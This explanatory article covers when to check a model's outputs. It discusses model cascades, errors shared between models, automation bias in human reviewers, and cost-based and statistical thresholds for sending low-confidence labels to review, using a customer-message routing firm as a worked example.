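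Cascades have also worked for labelling text. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared Jev with 19 language models on tasks such as identifying stance and hate speech. Jev did worse than the best language model on 14 of the 15 main tasks. According to Tang and Zheng, when Jev passed its low-confidence items to a language model, the combination matched or beat that model alone at 27% to 56% of the cost.

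Escalation would have done little for one of those tasks, rating empathy in conversations between people seeking and offering support. Jev was right on only 38.3% of the items to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.9, so a cascade would have accepted many wrong labels. A stronger model would hardly have helped, since Jev scored 26.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect and the best of the 19 language models scored 31.4. A much older and smaller model trained on examples of the task had scored 71.6 in an earlier study.

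A larger model isn't always a stronger one. Li trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read reports of medical trials and tried sending an earlier version's least confident answers to the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Estimated accuracy fell for every share of answers Li sent, though Li gives no margin of error. Unlike Gemma, the small model had been trained on this exact task.

Other models can also serve as the cheap first stage. Tang and Zheng describe a study of software agents in which, on an outside benchmark, a cascade starting with Jev cost more than one starting with a cheap text-writing model and was no more accurate.

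### Errors that both models make

Suppose the firm has a second model relabel 1,000 messages from band C, of which the first model labelled 550 correctly and 450 wrongly. The firm can choose between two checkers, X and Y, which are both 80% accurate on these messages. X's errors are unrelated to the first model's, while most of Y's are errors the first model also made. The counts are invented.

| | X right | X wrong | Y right | Y wrong |
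|---|---|---|---|---|
| First label right | 440 | 110 | 530 | 20 |
| First label wrong | 360 | 90 | 270 | 180 |

If the firm replaces every first label with the checker's, the number of errors depends only on the checker's own accuracy, and it will be 200 with either X or Y. X corrects more errors than Y, but it also changes more correct labels to wrong ones.

The overlap matters once the firm uses both answers. Suppose an employee who never makes mistakes settles every disagreement. Suppose also that when both models are wrong, they choose the same wrong department, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. With X, the employee reads 470 messages for $940, and 90 errors remain. That is 110 fewer than with X alone, which saves $2,200. With Y, the employee reads 290 messages for $580, and 180 errors remain. That prevents only 20 errors and saves $400, which is less than the employee's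 time costs.

Real checkers usually fall between these cases. On 350 JudgeBench pairs, Jev made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 24. They both got 15 pairs wrong, compared with about 5 expected if their errors had been unrelated. GPT-6 could still correct 60 of Jev's errors, which is why escalation worked so well there.

Rao and Callison-Burch found far more overlap among Jev's most confident errors. They took the 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded texts and compared them with three low-priced language models' verdicts on the same 84 items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. The expected figure was 50.3% if the errors were unrelated, allowing for how often each model gave that wrong answer to similar items. More expensive models from the same three companies matched 94.8%, though none was a flagship model. The language models also matched 86.5% of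 the most confident errors of another decision model, Perplexity's Decider.

A cascade therefore had little to gain. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to choose thresholds, no cascade that started with Jev and escalated to the low-priced models beat the best single model by more than 2.7 points. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the cascades still matched the best language model at less than half its cost on seven of nine sets.

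These results are consistent with Li and colleagues' success. When Jev gave its verdict a probability of 1, it was right on 97.8% of 2,332 items and wrong on about 50. Jev and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of those items, so GPT-6 could have corrected at most two of the errors. GPT-6's corrections came on the items where Jev was unsure, which are the ones a cascade escalates.

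Some shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. A member of Li's team re-examined 26 factual answers that both models had supposedly misjudged, and found that the evidence contradicted the reference label in 24. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, 62 of the 72 confident errors on sets with several human raters were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that were missing from the models' instructions. In that case the models' answers really were wrong, but another model with the same instructions would probably get them wrong too.

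The firm can find out how often its two models make the same mistakes by running both on a few hundred labelled messages and recording whether each is right, separately for confident and unconfident labels. If the models share nearly all their confident errors, a third similar model won't expose many of them, but a check that uses different information might. A customer's order history can show that a "billing" complaint is really about a lost parcel, even when every model that reads only the message labels it "billing".

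## What a check by a person adds

A person who reviews a model's answer may know things the model doesn't, such as what the customer said on the phone yesterday. But the reviewer usually sees the model's answer too, and people often accept it when it is wrong. A check's catch rate is the share of wrong answers it finds and corrects.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI-written draft replies to patients, some of which contained errors. The physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They submitted 35% to 45% of those drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

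### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision-support software, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Another review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, distinguishes two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, like a clerk who approves "billing" for a message that is plainly about a lost parcel. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt, like a clerk who overlooks a legal threat that the model didn't flag.

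In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures don't measure how often radiologists err with a real product.

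### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who is unsure can pass a case to someone else, but only if they notice their doubt. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to an AI makes people less willing to withhold an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose these questions because the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

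In the first experiment, people working alone declined 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, people working alone got 27.5% of the questions right across the experiments, compared with 9.2% for those with access to the AI. Some people must therefore have given up an answer they would have got right on their own. In one experiment, access to the AI also raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100.

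Small payments made people somewhat more careful. In the third of the four numbered studies, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. With these payments, those who had access to the AI consulted it less often, got 16% of the questions right instead of 11%, and declined to answer 8% instead of 2%. People working without the AI for the same payments declined to answer 41%. In the last study, the AI's advice appeared without participants requesting it, and the effect was just as large.

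The experiments don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because they used questions the model was known to fail. The newer models the researchers tried often got most of these questions right. If the AI had usually been right, the same readiness to follow it would have raised accuracy, and people might also have declined more or less often. The researchers didn't record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere. According to IBM Think, the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

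In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave varied whether the chatbot was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people got about 46% of the reasoning problems right on their own, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's overall accuracy, access to it would raise their average score as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time (0.375 × 71 + 0.625 × 31 = 46).

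That calculation matters to someone who wants help with a problem, while a firm that pays for a review wants to catch wrong answers. People who had opened the chat followed about 80% of its wrong advice. A reviewer who did the same would catch at most 20% of the wrong answers.

### What users think the model knows

Reviewers might catch more errors if they could tell from a model's explanation when its answer was likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which participants couldn't see.

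The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78 for three models. The participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers.

The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They kept only the estimates from cases where this wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace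 it. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

The participants weren't experts, and the models, such as GPT-3.5, are now old. Still, a firm shouldn't expect its reviewers to spot the doubtful messages by reading what the model wrote about them. The model's confidence is a better guide to which messages need checking, and the reviewer needs another source of information to correct them.

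### Seeing the AI's answer first

Anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people, some of whom saw a language model's suggestions, labelled texts on subjective questions. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's.

This also distorts tests of the model. When the researchers scored the model against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, its F1 score rose by up to 0.56 for some labels, enough to make a poor model look excellent. If the clerks who supply the firm's reference labels can see the model's choice, the firm will overestimate the model's accuracy and set its threshold too low.

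People can also be right about cases that an AI gets wrong and still make more errors than it does overall. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants classified 15 cases as cancer or benign, then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. Their first answers were right 53% of the time, while the AI was right on 12 of the 15 cases. But more than half of the participants had correctly classified two of the three cases that the AI got wrong. Seeing the predictions reduced their errors from 353 to 249 out of 750 answers. Copying the AI every time would have left 150, so the participants used it too little overall.

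### Confidence displays and explanations

Telling people how reliable an AI is can help, depending on what they are told. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had 272 people judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, based on facts such as age, education and working hours. One group worked without the AI. The others saw suggestions from an AI that was right about 32 of the 40. Some saw only the suggestions, while others also saw one of three kinds of information about the AI's reliability.

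The last three columns of the table give the odds that people followed the AI divided by the odds that they followed the bare suggestion, so 2 means that the odds doubled. The odds are the chance of following the suggestion divided by the chance of rejecting it.

| What people saw | Right decisions | Odds of following when the AI was right | When it was wrong but confident | When it was wrong and unsure |
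|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| With confidence in this case | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| With accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Knowing the AI's overall accuracy made no significant difference to people's scores, which makes sense because a figure like "80%" doesn't help people tell which suggestions to reject. People who saw the AI's confidence, or its record on similar cases, did significantly better than people working alone and slightly better than the AI. Both displays led people to follow right suggestions more often and to reject wrong ones that came with a warning. But when the AI was wrong and the display looked reassuring, people were more likely to follow the AI than if they had seen no figure.

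*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article for clinicians that draws on the same study, calls the record on similar cases especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The study's results support this only when the record is compared with the confidence display, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. The group working alone was recruited separately, and everyone learned after each decision whether it was right, which most reviewers don't.

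Written explanations have a worse record. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came in cases where the AI was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared different kinds of help for people solving visual puzzles. People who saw a language model's explanation accepted 84.2% of correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of wrong ones, compared with 75.8% and 37.5% for people who saw the predicted probability.

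Those who saw the probability were more sceptical of all the AI's answers, including the right ones. At these rates, they would make more right decisions overall only if the AI was right less than about 72% of the time. In the experiment, final accuracy didn't differ significantly between kinds of help, but people with any kind of help were far more accurate than people working alone, who got 24.6% right. For the firm, showing the probability would therefore suit band C, where 55% of labels are right, better than band A, where 98% are.

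### Where human review has worked

People can remove most errors when they have something to compare the output with. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can remember what the patient said, so a wrong drug name stands out. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. Review also takes time. In one simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

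The difficulty of checking probably explains part of the gap between these notes and the film questions, where participants had only their memories to check against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, finds that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently.

Doctors don't always copy an AI. In the trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some physicians received material from a chatbot before seeing patients. A classifier trained to tell their clinical notes from those of physicians without the chatbot did little better than chance, so the trial found no sign that those physicians had adopted the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

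Letting people overrule an AI can make the final result worse, even when the AI improves their decisions. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), participants made the right referral 51% of the time without help. They did better with an AI's help, but the AI did better still on its own. Each group of cases contained only five patients, and the AI was wrong about one of them, so the study is weak evidence of how well people catch an AI's errors.

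### Setting up the review

For short labels, the reviewer should choose a department before seeing the model's choice. The firm loses little time this way, since suggestions didn't make the people in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* any faster. Software can compare the two labels and send disagreements to a second person. It shouldn't automatically accept the reviewer's label, because the model may be more accurate on easy messages.

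Before reading a drafted reply, the reviewer can read the customer's message and order history and list what the reply has to contain. Writing a full reply from scratch would defeat the purpose of having a draft. Anything on the list but not in the draft is an omission the reviewer might otherwise have missed.

If reviewers do see the model's answer, the firm should show them the model's measured accuracy on similar messages. That is 55% in band C, not the stated 70%, and 88% for the Portuguese messages in band A, not the band's 98%. A link to the order history is more useful than a paragraph from the model justifying its label.

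Reviewers also need enough time. At $40 an hour, the firm's $2 check pays for three minutes. Checking all 3,000 messages in band C would take 150 hours a day, or 25 people working six hours each. Ten people would have only 72 seconds per message and would probably look up fewer orders. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system that gave its staff more to read by having AI draft replies to every patient message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The 75 health workers in the study used only 19.4% of the drafts. It is better to give reviewers fewer messages, chosen by confidence, than to have them skim everything.

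### Measuring the catch rate

The firm can measure its own catch rate by mixing messages with known wrong labels into the reviewers' work. If it adds 40 such messages to band C over a month and the reviewers correct 32, the catch rate is 80%. If a reviewer notices a wrong label but changes it to another wrong department, the error doesn't count as caught.

Forty cases give only a rough estimate, with a 95% Wilson interval of 65% to 90%. Band C has 1,350 wrong labels a day, so reviewers who check all of it might miss about 140 to 470 of them. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 250 planted errors. The firm also can't use so few cases to rank its staff, since a reviewer who finds 8 out of 10 could have a true catch rate between 49% and 94%.

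The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If the firm swaps in random departments, the labels will be obviously wrong. Errors that reviewers caught in the past are also too easy to spot, because they exclude the ones reviewers missed. A better source is the random sample of 1,000 messages that clerks labelled without seeing the model's choice. It should contain about 179 of the model's own mistakes, both obvious and subtle.

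The firm should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not which messages contain them, and its software must restore the right label before anyone acts on the message. It should plant only a few at a time. Band A normally has one wrong label in 50, and reviewers who started finding one in ten might become more alert, which would make the catch rate look too high. Measuring the catch rate at two workloads, such as 100 and 200 messages per person per day, would show how much it falls when people have to hurry.

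Reviewers can also change right labels to wrong ones, so the firm needs to count how often they do. In band A, reviewers with a catch rate of 80% would correct 64 of the 80 wrong labels each day. If they also changed 2% of the 3,920 right labels to wrong ones, they would add 78 errors, and the band would end the day with 94 errors instead of 80.

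## Where to draw the line between accepting and checking

Once a firm has measured how often its labels are wrong and what share of the errors its reviewers catch, it can work out which labels to check before acting. Suppose a label has probability p of being wrong, an uncorrected error costs L, a check costs c, and reviewers catch a fraction d of errors.

1. Accepting the label costs pL on average.
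2. Checking it costs c, plus p(1 − d)L for the errors the reviewer misses.
3. Checking is cheaper when c + p(1 − d)L is less than pL, which simplifies to pdL > c.
4. Dividing by dL gives the line: check when p is greater than c/(dL).

For the firm that sorts 10,000 messages, checking a label costs $2 and an error costs $20. If reviewers caught every error, checking would save money whenever the error rate was above 2/20, or 10%. Band B's stated confidence of 0.92 implies an 8% error rate, so a firm that believed it would accept those labels. But 12% of them are wrong, so the firm should check them.

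| Checked before acting | Daily cost if reviewers catch every error | Daily cost if they catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $35,800 | $35,800 |
| Band C | $14,800 | $20,200 |
| Bands B and C | $13,600 | $20,440 |
| Everything | $20,000 | $27,160 |

If checks catch 80% of errors, the line rises to 12.5%, because each check prevents less damage. Band B now falls just below the line, and checking only band C is cheapest, though by only $240 a day. Misjudging cases near the line costs little, but leaving band C unchecked would cost another $15,600.

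If reviewers also change some right labels to wrong ones, checking is worthwhile only at a higher probability of error. The threshold is (c/L + s)/(d + s), where c is the cost of a check, L is the loss from a wrong label, d is the share of wrong labels that reviewers correct, and s is the share of right labels they spoil. With c/L = 0.1, d = 80% and s = 2%, the threshold is 14.6%. The cost c should also include any harm from the delay.

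### Chow's reject option

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind in 1970 for machines that recognise patterns. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining to answer carries a loss of c. The machine should decline when the probability of its best answer is 1 − c or less. The firm's check costs a tenth as much as an error, so c is 0.1, and under Chow's rule the firm should accept labels with a probability above 0.9.

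The cost of declining can vary from case to case, so it can include the errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, sending them a band B message costs $2 for the check plus $0.48 for missed errors, or $2.48 in total. Accepting the label costs $2.40, so the firm should accept it.

Chow assumed that the machine has the true probabilities. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using his rule when the confidence scores are estimates, as they nearly always are. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that the rule does poorly when the estimates are far off, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. The firm could set one threshold for "billing" and another for "sales".

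However, the probabilities don't have to be exact. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the decision depends only on whether the machine's answer has a probability above 0.8 of being correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that learning whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96 wouldn't change the decision.

Chow also described how errors fall as more cases go to reviewers. If the firm's reviewers catch every error, each check removes an average of 0.45 errors in band C, 0.12 in band B and 0.02 in band A. The firm should stop when the next check would remove fewer than 0.1 errors, because preventing a $20 error would then cost more than $20. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that on a graph of errors against cases declined, the slope at any point equals the threshold there.

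### What a check is worth

The comparison behind Good's theorem also shows how much to pay for a check. A check is worth pdL, the average loss it prevents. If it catches 80% of errors, it is worth $0.32 in band A, $1.92 in band B and $7.20 in band C. A perfect check would be worth $0.40, $2.40 and $9.00, so no check of a band A label is worth more than 40 cents.

The firm can also use these figures to choose between reviewers. Suppose a specialist charges $3 a message and catches every error. In band C, a specialist's check would save $6.00 a message after the fee, compared with $5.20 for an ordinary reviewer's, so the firm would gain $2,400 a day by using specialists instead for all 3,000 messages. In band B, a specialist's check would cost more than the errors it prevented.

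Measuring the error rate can also save money. If checks catch every error, learning that band B's error rate is 12%, not 8%, saves the firm $1,200 a day, so labelling 1,000 messages for $2,000 pays for itself in two days. If they catch only 80%, both rates are below the line, so learning the true rate wouldn't change what the firm does with band B and would be worth nothing for that decision.

### When some errors cost more than others

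Using a single confidence threshold means treating every error as if it costs the same. Suppose a model gives a message a probability of 0.95 for "general enquiry", 0.04 for "billing" and 0.01 for "legal", and that misdirecting a billing question costs $20 while missing a legal threat costs $2,000. Accepting "general enquiry" then costs 0.04 × $20 + 0.01 × $2,000 = $20.80 on average, so this label needs a check more than most labels in band C. If misfiling a thank-you note costs the firm $1, a $2 check isn't worth it even when the label is certainly wrong.

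The firm should therefore rank messages by expected loss rather than confidence. Small probabilities then become important, and they are often the least reliable. For example, Jev's rounding to steps of 0.01 could make the expected loss from a legal threat look ten times too high.

A firm that doesn't know what an error costs can still calculate the loss, L, above which checking pays, which is c/(pd). With an 80% catch rate, that threshold is $5.56 in band C, $20.83 in band B and $125 in band A. Someone who can't say exactly what a misdirected complaint costs may still be sure that it is less than $125, in which case checking band A answers isn't worthwhile.

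### When the worst error could be catastrophic

Two policies can have the same average loss even if one carries a small risk of a much larger loss. Suppose that under one policy, 26.9% of cases lose $20 each, while under another, 1.9% lose $20 and 0.1% lose $5,000. Both lose $5.38 per case on average, but the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is $20 under the first policy and $518 under the second. Statisticians call this average over the worst cases conditional value at risk. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets a company set a limit on it, or on the probability of a particular severe event, and then look for the cheapest policy that stays within the limit.

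Such a limit helps only if the company can estimate how often rare, severe errors happen and how much they cost. An error that happens once in a million cases may not appear in the company's records, and its cost may be a guess. If one such error could bankrupt the company, it also can't count on later savings to make up for the loss. It is safer to list the actions that could do irreparable harm, such as deleting a customer's records, and require a check for all of them whatever the model's confidence.

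Lowering the line doesn't remove the danger if reviewers miss things. If they catch 80% of disasters, a fifth still get through even when the firm checks every case. The firm would need a better check or would have to stop the model from taking those actions.

### When there aren't enough reviewers

The cost rule may require more checks than the staff can make. If the firm's reviewers can check only 1,500 messages a day, they should choose the ones where a check prevents the largest loss, which are all in band C. That leaves another 1,500 band C messages unchecked, and the firm would gain by paying up to $7.20 for each extra check.

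If checks take different amounts of time, the firm should rank cases by the loss prevented per minute. A three-minute check in band C prevents $7.20 of losses, or $2.40 a minute. A 30-minute review of a draft contract prevents $40 of losses, but only $1.33 a minute, so it should wait.

With a fixed threshold, a billing fault that doubles the number of messages also doubles the number that go to the same reviewers, who will probably hurry and miss more errors. Working down the ranked list until time runs out keeps the workload steady, but the error rate among accepted answers rises on the busiest days.

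### Choosing a threshold that meets an error limit

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) note in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that costs can be hard to specify, such as when a self-driving car must decide whether to hand control back to its driver. A firm can instead limit the error rate among accepted answers and look for the lowest confidence threshold that meets that limit. Labelled cases can support this choice with a guarantee, though what is guaranteed depends on the method.

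The simplest method fixes the threshold before anyone looks at the labels. If n labelled cases are above the threshold and k of them are wrong, the upper bound b on the error rate solves

Σ<sub>j=0…k</sub> C(n, j) b<sup>j</sup>(1 − b)<sup>n−j</sup> = δ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. If the true error rate were b, a sample of n cases would contain k or fewer errors with probability δ. Suppose the firm finds 8 errors in 400 labels from band A. With δ at 5%, the bound b is 3.6%, although the measured rate is 2%. To support a limit of 3%, the firm would need roughly 850 labels with the same measured error rate.

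The bound assumes the cases are independent. Li found that among the most confident 80% of a model's answers about medical trials, 2.6% were wrong. With about 974 answers accepted at that cutoff, the formula gives an upper bound of about 3.6%. But many of the questions were about the same article, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

A firm that tries several thresholds has to use a stricter bound for each, because the one it chooses may look good by luck. With three thresholds, it can divide δ by three, which raises the bound for band A to about 4.1%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for language models when the list of thresholds is fixed in advance.

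Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, selection with guaranteed risk, reduces the number of thresholds to test. The software sorts the labelled cases by confidence and starts in the middle. If the bound at that threshold is below the limit, it tries a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the range, so a sample of 5,000 cases needs 13 steps, and each step uses a thirteenth of δ.

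The method was tested on a network that classified small photographs with about 93.5% accuracy, with δ set at 0.1%. With an error limit of 1%, it accepted the network's answers for 78.6% of new photographs, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. With a limit of 5%, it accepted 96.0%, and 4.86% of those were wrong. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are uncalibrated or rank answers poorly, but with a poor ranking the method may accept very few answers.

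### What conformal risk control promises

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, take a different approach. Their method picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

[n/(n + 1)] × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the average loss on n labelled cases, B is the largest possible loss and α is the limit. The second term allows for the next case turning out as badly as possible. On average, the loss on the next case will then be no more than α.

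The loss must never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. The firm can use a loss of 1 if it accepts a wrong label and 0 otherwise, because accepting fewer labels can't add to those errors. A random sample of 1,000 messages should contain about 44 wrong labels in bands A and B. The left side of the formula is then 45/1,001, or 4.5%, so a firm with a limit of 5% can accept both bands. But 6.3% of the labels it accepts will be wrong. This figure can exceed 5% because the method limits accepted errors as a share of all messages, including those that reviewers see.

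The error rate among accepted answers doesn't satisfy the condition, because it can fall when the threshold is lowered. If a firm accepts ten labels and one is wrong, the rate is 10%, but if it lowers the threshold and accepts ten more that are all correct, the rate falls to 5%. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a published rule picks the lowest confidence threshold that passes on the sample, and the accepted error rate then exceeds the limit. The paper's remedy starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data and uses the sample to extend it by a limited number of cases. It accepted more answers in three question-answering tests, but gained little when the starting threshold had a small safety margin. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*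 (2026) gives a more general condition for losses that can rise or fall in this way, which depends on how much the chosen setting changes when one case is missing from the sample.

| Method | What it limits | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial bound at a threshold fixed beforehand | The accepted error rate | The true rate is below the bound for at least 95% of possible samples, if δ is 5% |
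| Selection with guaranteed risk | The accepted error rate | The same, even though the sample also chose the threshold |
| Conformal risk control | A loss that can't rise with caution, such as accepted errors per message | The average over all possible samples and the next case is within the limit |

The last guarantee holds only on average, and a firm has only one sample, which may be an unlucky one. Angelopoulos and colleagues used their method to outline polyps in medical images, allowing it to miss 10% of the polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many of the individual splits must have exceeded the limit.

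If the limit on the error rate among accepted answers is lower than the system's overall error rate, any method must withhold some answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that the share withheld must be at least (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the overall error rate and α is the limit. One large model had an error rate of 24% at finding names in text, so a 10% limit would require it to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers. For the firm, a 3% limit gives a minimum of 15.4%. In practice it would have to withhold 60%, because only band A meets the limit. Most of the difference arises because the confidence figures rank the labels imperfectly.

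Software can apply a threshold to each claim in a long draft. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a method that makes doubtful claims less specific, so "on 3 May" might become "in the spring". The method allows the error to go slightly above its target. When the researchers repeated each experiment with 100 fresh calibration samples, the error stayed close to that target.

### When the guarantee no longer applies

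All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Conformal risk control makes a slightly weaker assumption, that the cases are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probabilities. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that real data may not meet even this condition.

Suppose the firm has enough labels to guarantee that no more than 3% of accepted band A labels are wrong. This guarantee applies only to the mix of messages it was based on. If the firm then launches a new product, questions about it make up a tenth of the band, and the model gets 30% of those wrong, the band's error rate rises from 2% to 4.8%.

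A guarantee about the average also doesn't cover each group within it. In band A, for example, 12% of the labels on Portuguese messages are wrong, so the firm should treat those messages like band B when it decides what to check. The firm could seek a separate guarantee for each language, but a 3% limit would require about 100 checked labels per language, even if none were wrong. Small groups may never have enough, and the firm would then have to check them or accept the uncertainty.

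### How much review company agents need

Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI applied similar reasoning to AI agents that do office work, in a method called READY. A company sets a target for how often the agent and its reviewers together must get the right result. READY uses half of the test cases to find the cheapest threshold that appears to meet the target, then tests that threshold unchanged on the other half. The threshold passes only if a 95% lower bound on the combined success rate reaches the target.

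One study tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its verdict, and software accepted the verdicts above a confidence threshold and marked the rest for a clinician. The agents searched the records before answering, so these weren't first-pass answers, but the threshold works the same way.

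GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required sending 39.2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts for review, but 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Claude's confidence was better at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.681 against 0.601). On the second half of the cases, about 84% of Claude's verdicts that were not sent for review were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

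Other agents show why the second test matters. GLM-5.2 needed review for only 10.9% of cases, and its estimated success rate of 76.2% was just over the target, but it failed because the lower bound on that rate was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence figures, and the only threshold that met the target in the first half sent every case to a reviewer. Chatrath and colleagues also required each threshold to beat its target by 5 points in the first half. Across a range of targets, 95% of thresholds chosen this way passed the second test, compared with 46% without the margin.

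No clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, however many they received and however hard they were. They calculated that Claude Sonnet 5 would pass if reviewers were right at least 67.7% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna would need 89.0%, so it would fail if reviewers were even slightly less accurate than assumed. A hospital would have to measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on these results, and might well want a target higher than 76%.

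### A moderation system that predicts its own errors

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a system to decide which of a language model's content-moderation decisions a person should review. To predict whether a decision is wrong, the system uses the option probabilities, the model's stated confidence, and whether the model reported that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive. These reports can also be used to choose the next step. A post with missing context can go to a senior reviewer, while a gap in the policy may call for new rules.

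The researchers set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an error. They tested the system on about 900 decisions by GPT-4o-mini, 150 of them wrong. They report a total cost of $38 when the system chose which decisions to review, compared with $132 using the best single confidence measure and $127 accepting every decision without review. The system used 148 reviews, while the single measure used 331.

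But $38 understates what a platform would spend, because the published formula counts the benefit of catching errors twice. It adds the cost of reviews and missed errors, then subtracts the loss avoided whenever a reviewer catches an error. Without the subtraction, the published figures imply a total of about $123 for the new system and $219 for the single measure. The new system therefore costs much less than the older way of choosing what to review, but only slightly less than reviewing nothing, which costs $127. For the other six models in this test, the same calculation gives totals slightly or well above $127.

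The cost rule explains this result. When a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, even a perfect check pays only if the decision is more than 64% likely to be wrong. About two thirds of the 148 decisions sent for review were wrong, just above that threshold. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the customers a platform would lose. Counting the harm to people who see violent or hateful posts would raise that estimate and justify more reviews.

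## When the check can come after the action

A firm can also act on a label at once and check it afterwards, so the customer doesn't have to wait. A reviewer who finds an error may still prevent most of the damage. This works well when the firm can undo the action and finds errors before other work depends on them, when the errors don't all arrive together, and when waiting would cause real problems.

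### Comparing the two orders

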